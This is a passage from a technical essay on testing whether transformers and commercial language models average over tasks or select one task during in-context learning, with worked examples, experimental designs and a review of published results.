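Random inputs almost never produce long contexts that stay ambiguous. If the first bit isn't one of the three, the two functions agree on half of all inputs, so the chance that 20 random inputs all fail to separate them is about one in a million. A tester who wants such contexts therefore has to put them into the training distribution. Panwar and colleagues' prompts with a zero in the first position were permanently ambiguous, but the posterior for those prompts was always 2/3, a value the network could have memorized.

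Mixing informative and uninformative examples avoids that weakness. A single example with input (0, 1) can set the posterior, and any number of examples with input (1, 0) can follow without changing it, because they depend only on the first weight, which has the same distribution under both tasks. For the query (0, 1), the exact posterior and both predictions are then the same after two examples as after 200.

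This design tests the effect of length itself. If a network averages over tasks, adding uninformative examples shouldn't change its output. If it favours one task more strongly merely because the context is longer, its output will move towards that task's prediction. If it averages the evidence across examples instead of adding it up, as in the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, the uninformative examples will dilute the evidence, and the output will move towards an equally weighted blend of the tasks' predictions.

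### Sources that switch

The usual posterior rests on the assumption that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, which Minka (2002) makes explicit in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. A context that changes source halfway violates that assumption.

With the coins whose probabilities of heads are 0.2 and 0.8, fifty tosses of the second coin favour it by about 42 nats. If the source then switches to the first coin, it takes about 50 more tosses to bring the odds back to even. For most of those tosses, averaging and selection both predict as if the second coin were still in use. They briefly disagree again when the odds are near even, about 100 tosses into the sequence. But a network trained only on single-source sequences has seen practically no such contexts, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary ambiguity.

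It is better to train on sequences that switch between sources. If there are two sources and the source changes with probability *h* before each new example, then even when the last example certainly came from source A, the next one comes from source B with probability *h*. The exact prediction therefore never gives source A a weight above 1 − *h*, so at every length averaging and selection differ by at least *h* times the gap between the two sources' predictions. With *h* = 0.05, the minimum difference is 5% of the gap. The posterior also passes through the middle of its range shortly after each switch, which gives the tester ambiguous prompts even late in a long sequence.

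### Sequences that mix their sources

In some data, a blend is the right answer however long the context is. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, trained transformers on sequences in which each new symbol depends on one earlier symbol. The distance back to that symbol, called the lag, is chosen again for each new symbol. Each sequence has its own lag probabilities, which the transformer has to infer.

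Suppose a sequence uses lag 1 for 70% of its symbols and lag 2 for the rest. If lag 1 gives a symbol a probability of 0.9 and lag 2 gives it 0.1, its true probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. More data makes the estimate of the 70% more precise but doesn't move it towards 100%. A network that used only lag 1 would output 0.9 and would still be wrong by 0.24 after a million symbols.

In his note, Minka calls Bayesian model averaging "soft model selection" because its weights express only uncertainty about which single hypothesis is true, and that uncertainty disappears as data accumulate. To combine hypotheses instead, he proposes Bayesian averaging over all possible combinations, treating each as its own hypothesis. The exact predictor that D'Angelo and Flammarion derive does this by averaging over every possible set of lag probabilities. In a long sequence, selecting the most probable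 *set* would give nearly the same prediction as averaging over the sets, but selecting a single lag would not.

An in-between output can therefore reflect either uncertainty about the source or a correct inference that the source is mixed. A tester who knows how the training data was produced can tell which applies, but this is much harder with natural text.

In these experiments, the networks also did worst relative to the exact predictor on long contexts. Three-layer transformers performed about as well as a single step of mirror descent, a method that starts from equal weights and multiplies each by a factor based on the evidence. One step comes close to the exact average for short sequences, but not for longer ones. Five-layer transformers did about as well as two steps. The shortfall shows that long contexts don't automatically bring a network closer to the Bayesian answer, but it isn't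 a sign of selection, since the step produces a blend of lags.

### When no task in the mixture is true

Even if none of the tasks generated the data, the posterior usually concentrates on the one whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in KL divergence.

Minka gives an example with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each hypothesis uses only one circle. An equal vote among the three hypotheses is always right. Bayesian averaging starts near that vote, but as data arrive it shifts its weight to the circle that fits slightly better, and its accuracy falls. According to Minka, even if two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second ends up with all the weight.

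The posterior can take a very long time to settle on the better hypothesis, and it can look decided long before then. Suppose both hypotheses assume that 20% of labels are wrong, and they make their mistakes independently. After 1,000 examples, one will typically have made about 18 fewer mistakes than the other by chance, which shifts the log odds in its favour by about 25 nats. The posterior is then nearly certain, but which hypothesis it favours is almost random. If their true error rates differ by 0.01 percentage points, it takes about 30 million examples for the expected difference in mistakes to become as large as the typical difference due to chance.

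Averaging and selection can therefore agree in a long context even when both are wrong. A network that gives a clear in-between answer there is following neither account, even if that answer predicts well. *In-Context Occam's Razor* shows the expected behaviour. The network trained on orders 1 and 3 was also given sequences of order 4, which neither task can produce. In contexts of at least 200 symbols, its output followed the order-3 statistics, the closest approximation available from its training tasks.

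## Applying the test to language models

Nobody designed the training text of a commercial language model as a task mixture, so there is no list of tasks and no record of how often each one occurred. Without those frequencies, a tester can't compute the posterior. The tester also lacks the component predictions, because there is no copy of the model trained on one task alone. Some companies also give customers only a few of the highest token probabilities, or only sampled answers. A tester can partly fill these gaps by prompting the model.

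### A procedure for unknown priors

The tester chooses two tasks, such as two rules for labelling strings of bits, and queries to which the rules give different one-token answers.

The component predictions come from long, unambiguous prompts. The tester gives the model many examples that only rule A explains and records the probability of A's answer to the query, then records the probability of the same answer after many examples that only rule B explains. Mislabeling a fifth of the examples at random helps, because otherwise one example can settle which rule applies. Suppose A's answer gets a probability of 0.80 after prompts from A and 0.20 after prompts from B.

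The prior comes from the shortest ambiguous prompts, which contain only inputs on which the two rules agree. A fifth of the labels are again wrong, so that the prompts indicate how reliable the labels are. Suppose the model now gives A's answer to the query a probability of 0.56. The blend coefficient is (0.56 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1 for rule A. This is the model's effective prior for these prompts, and it may differ from rule A's share of the training text.

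The tester then adds examples on which the rules disagree. A label that matches rule A is four times as probable under A as under B, so it should multiply the odds by 4:

| Added examples | Odds of rule A | A's answer under averaging | A's answer under selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| One that matches A | 6 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Two that match A | 24 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| One that matches B | 0.375 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
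| One of each | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The tester has to get the factor of 4 from the unambiguous prompts. If the tester instead fitted both the starting odds and the evidence per example to the ambiguous prompts, a model with a sharpness of 2 would be indistinguishable from an averaging model that receives twice as much evidence, measured in log odds.

A third rule can also spoil the estimate. To check for one, the tester can add queries on which A and B give the same answer. That answer should get a probability of 0.80 regardless of the odds between A and B. If it gets only 0.65, something else is influencing the output, and the blend coefficient no longer measures the posterior.

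When only samples are available, 100 answers to one prompt estimate a probability of 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is enough to distinguish it from 0.80 but not to measure the sharpness precisely. On multiple-choice questions, models can also favour an option because of its position. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) asks each question several times, rotates the answers through the positions, and combines the results.

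*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to estimate the prior before judging the updates. In its experiments, language models were given the results of biased coin flips, and their predictions differed from Bayesian ones mainly because their priors were miscalibrated. Their updates were broadly right.

If the outputs match the averaging column on individual prompts, the model behaves as though it averages over these two rules. This wouldn't show that the rules were separate tasks in training, or that the model would treat another pair of rules the same way.

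### Five commercial models on self-inverse maps

Dalal and colleagues gave their involution test, in which the structured maps swap 16 numbers in pairs, to five commercial models. They told each model that a function on the integers 0 to 15 was a bijection (a one-to-one mapping), listed up to seven input-output pairs, and asked for the next output. They used 100 sequences per model, except for Claude, where they used 50 because of the cost.

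For the OpenAI models, they took the five highest token probabilities and spread the remainder evenly over the other answers. For Claude and Gemini, they drew 20 answers per prompt and used the frequencies. They compared the results with the exact average for equal priors:

| Model | Entropy error (bits) | Error in implicit class posterior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
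| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

All five models predate the current frontier, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models. In all five, entropy fell as examples accumulated and the implicit posterior moved in the right direction. But the errors were far larger than those of the small network trained for this task, which were 0.011 bits and 0.004. Dalal and colleagues warn that the comparison is unequal because the small network was tested on its training distribution and they could read its full output.

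The measurement alone can produce errors of this size. If a model spread its probability evenly over 14 numbers, its entropy would be 3.81 bits, but an estimate from 20 sampled answers would average only about 3.25. Dalal and colleagues computed their 95% intervals (±0.15 bits for the sampled models and ±0.08 for the others) by resampling the sequences, which doesn't correct this bias.

The prior is a bigger problem, because the prompt never mentions involutions, which make up half the functions. Under a literal reading of the prompt, with every bijection treated as equally likely, a model's implicit posterior would be close to 0. If half the test sequences came from each task, its expected posterior error would be 0.5, because the exact posteriors average to the prior. Claude's error of 0.50 could therefore come from a reasonable reading of the prompt.

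Suppose instead that a model averages perfectly but starts with a prior of 0.05 for involutions. After two examples with four different numbers, the exact posterior is 0.55 and the model's is 0.06. If the next example confirms a swap and another new pair follows, the exact posterior is 0.95 and the model's is 0.52. The model's errors would be 0.49 and 0.44 even though it made every update correctly.

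The procedure above would separate the two kinds of error. Between those two queries, the examples multiply the odds of an involution by about 16.5, whatever the prior. A tester could infer the odds from the model's output at the first query and check whether they had risen by that factor at the second. The published averages don't allow this check, so they don't show whether the model averages over tasks or selects one.

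### Answers after written reasoning

Dalal and colleagues also prompted three of the models to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy was 9.0% for GPT-4o, 7.5% for Gemini and 6.0% for Claude, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 numbers. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's next-token probabilities gave 21.4% accuracy, and they assigned 98.7% probability to the right answer on queries where the evidence for a swap was strong. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o correctly described the function as a bijection but missed the swaps and guessed among the unused numbers.

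The comparison uses one prompt template and small samples, but it shows the two ways of getting an answer can give very different results. Written reasoning also changes what the final probabilities mean. Suppose a model writes "the rule is to copy the first bit" in 60% of its attempts and "the rule is the majority" in the rest. After either sentence, the next token will be nearly certain, which looks like selection, but over many attempts the answers will split 60 to 40, as they would under averaging.

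If a model reasons before it answers, the tester has to sample the whole response many times. Even then, the tester can't use the answer frequencies to distinguish averaging from posterior sampling. The rule stated in each response would show that the model commits to one rule within that response.

### When the answer is always the simple one

*In-Context Occam's Razor* tested GPT-4 with 50 prompts per condition. When the examples fit "copy the first bit" and a majority rule equally well, GPT-4's top answers mostly followed "copy the first bit".

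A modest preference for the simple rule would be enough to produce this result. Suppose the inputs have seven bits and the prior is split equally between two tasks, copying one bit and taking the majority of three. There are 7 copying rules and 35 majority rules, and the rules within each task are equally likely. Also suppose the intended majority rule doesn't use the first bit.

Enough ambiguous examples eliminate every copying rule except copying the first bit, but they leave four majority rules. One is the intended rule, and the other three combine the first bit with two of the intended rule's three bits. All four agree with the first bit on every ambiguous input, so ambiguous examples can't eliminate them. The posterior probability of copying is then (1/7) / (1/7 + 4/35), or 0.56.

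On a query where the first bit and the intended majority differ, the remaining majority rules sometimes give the same answer as the first bit. Averaging gives the first bit's value a probability of 0.78 on three-quarters of such queries and 0.56 on the rest, while selection gives it 1. Under both accounts, the top answer is always the simple one, even though the posterior is close to even.

The preference could also come from training text in which simple rules are common. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT models given underspecified examples consistently favored some features over others, such as a text's sentiment over its particular words.

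The test included a second set of prompts to check that GPT-4 could learn the majority rule. In every example in this set, the label matched the majority rule but not the first bit. GPT-4's answers agreed with the majority rule more often than on the first set. But because there are only two labels, every label was the opposite of the first bit, so "flip the first bit" also fits every example. It gives the majority answer to every query in the set too. GPT-4 may have used this rule, which is about as simple as copying the first bit, instead of the majority rule.

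To rule this out, the tester would need some examples where the majority rule agrees with the first bit and some where it doesn't. The probabilities GPT-4 assigns to both labels on ambiguous prompts would then show how strongly it favours the simple rule.

### A test that needs no prior

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for the *martingale property*, which Bayesian predictions must satisfy under any prior when the order of the examples carries no information. A model has this property if its prediction for the next example equals its average prediction for any later one, taken over the examples it predicts in between.

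In the worked example with two rules, the averaging model gives A's answer a probability of 0.56. If the next label matches A, its probability for a similar query rises to 0.714. If the label matches B, it falls to 0.364. Weighted by how likely the model considers each label, the average is

$$0.56 \times 0.714 + 0.44 \times 0.364 = 0.56$$

A selecting model's prediction starts at 0.80. It stays at 0.80 if the next label matches A and drops to 0.20 if the label matches B, so the average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is below the initial 0.80. The test can therefore detect selection without a known prior, as long as one more example could change which rule is more probable.

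Passing the test is weak evidence of averaging. A model that ignores its examples and always answers 0.5 passes, and so does a model that has selected one task and won't change its choice as it sees more examples. Failing the test isn't evidence of selection, because any systematic drift causes a failure.

Falck and colleagues gave language models sequences of coin flips, of normally distributed numbers, and of short patient records that linked a symptom to a disease. They compared the models' continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the expected range for 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 more flips. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the patient records.

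Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. That holds for exact Bayesian prediction, but the test doesn't measure how far a model's predictions are from Bayesian ones. Small errors also accumulate when a model conditions on its own output, so they kept the continuations short. For example, a 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps.

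Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, instead measured how much such departures increase the loss. After 256 symbols, the loss of two Qwen2.5 models was 0.011 to 0.020 bits higher than that of Bayesian predictions for sequences with two distinct symbols, and 0.022 to 0.039 bits higher with four. These figures include a correction that mixes in 1% of a uniform distribution. Chlon and colleagues also prove that the expected loss for a single ordering of the examples equals the loss of the prediction averaged over orderings, plus a non-negative term. A model can therefore be sensitive to order with only a small increase in loss.

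They also compared the models with a rule that predicts the observed frequencies, which amounts to choosing the best-fitting source. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictions, especially with few examples. After a single symbol, the frequency rule gives every other symbol a probability of zero, while the models gave the unseen symbols a total probability of up to 0.68. This is evidence that the models didn't commit to one function. But the experiment, like the coin tests of Falck and colleagues, used one kind of source, so it doesn't test whether the models average over tasks.

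In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The early drift occurs in the short contexts that matter most for telling averaging from selection.

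*Martingale Score* (2025) tests the martingale property by regressing the change in a model's belief on its earlier belief. For a Bayesian model, the slope is zero. If the tester estimates the earlier belief from a few samples, sampling error alone pushes the slope below zero, because a belief measured too high will usually seem to fall.

### Studies that report probabilities

Several other studies report answer probabilities for language models, but as of October 2026 none appears to compare averaging with selection on individual ambiguous prompts.

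Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a particular persona, and recorded the probability that its next answer would fit too. For *N* examples, they modelled the log odds as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *b* stands for the prior log odds. The curve rises smoothly and predicted held-out averages very well, with a correlation of 0.98 for the full model, which also covers direct changes to the network's internal activations. With α above zero, each further example adds less evidence than the last, whereas Bayes' rule would add the same amount each time if the examples were equally informative.

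Bigelow and colleagues estimated *b* from the same data, so the fit is not a test of the prior. They also fitted averages over many prompts, and averaging can hide jumps on individual prompts.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) used prompts that mixed examples of several tasks, with 20 examples of each. In every set of tasks, all the models gave at least two of the tasks' answers a non-negligible median probability. A model that selected one task per prompt could hardly produce this result, because it can't select each of two tasks on more than half the prompts. But the prompts contained several tasks, so the models were right to spread probability across several answers, and the result doesn't show how they handle uncertainty about a single task. The probabilities also weren't equal, even though each task had the same number of examples.

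Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models saw 100 flips of a coin and had to predict the next flip after each one. The probability that smaller models gave to heads often stayed too close to 0.5, while that of larger models often moved towards 0 or 1 even when the coin's probability of heads was 0.25 or 0.75. A selected coin would still land heads about a quarter or three-quarters of the time, so selecting a coin wouldn't produce this result. The larger models may have treated "Predict the next flip" as a request for the likelier side. Asking for the probability of heads in words would help to check this.

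Another test by Samanta and colleagues comes closer to comparing averaging with selection. The model receives up to 50 film ratings by a user who belongs to one of four types, then predicts that user's rating of another film. They asked each model for the probability of each type, its prediction given each type, and a direct prediction. They mainly report the prediction for the most probable type, but they also calculated the average over types and found the results largely consistent.

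The agreement doesn't show which strategy the models use, because Samanta and colleagues did the combining themselves. The two calculations also agree whenever the prompt is unambiguous. A tester could instead compare the direct prediction with both calculations after the first few ratings, on films that the types rate differently. This comparison would use the model's own probabilities throughout, so it would need no outside estimate of the prior.
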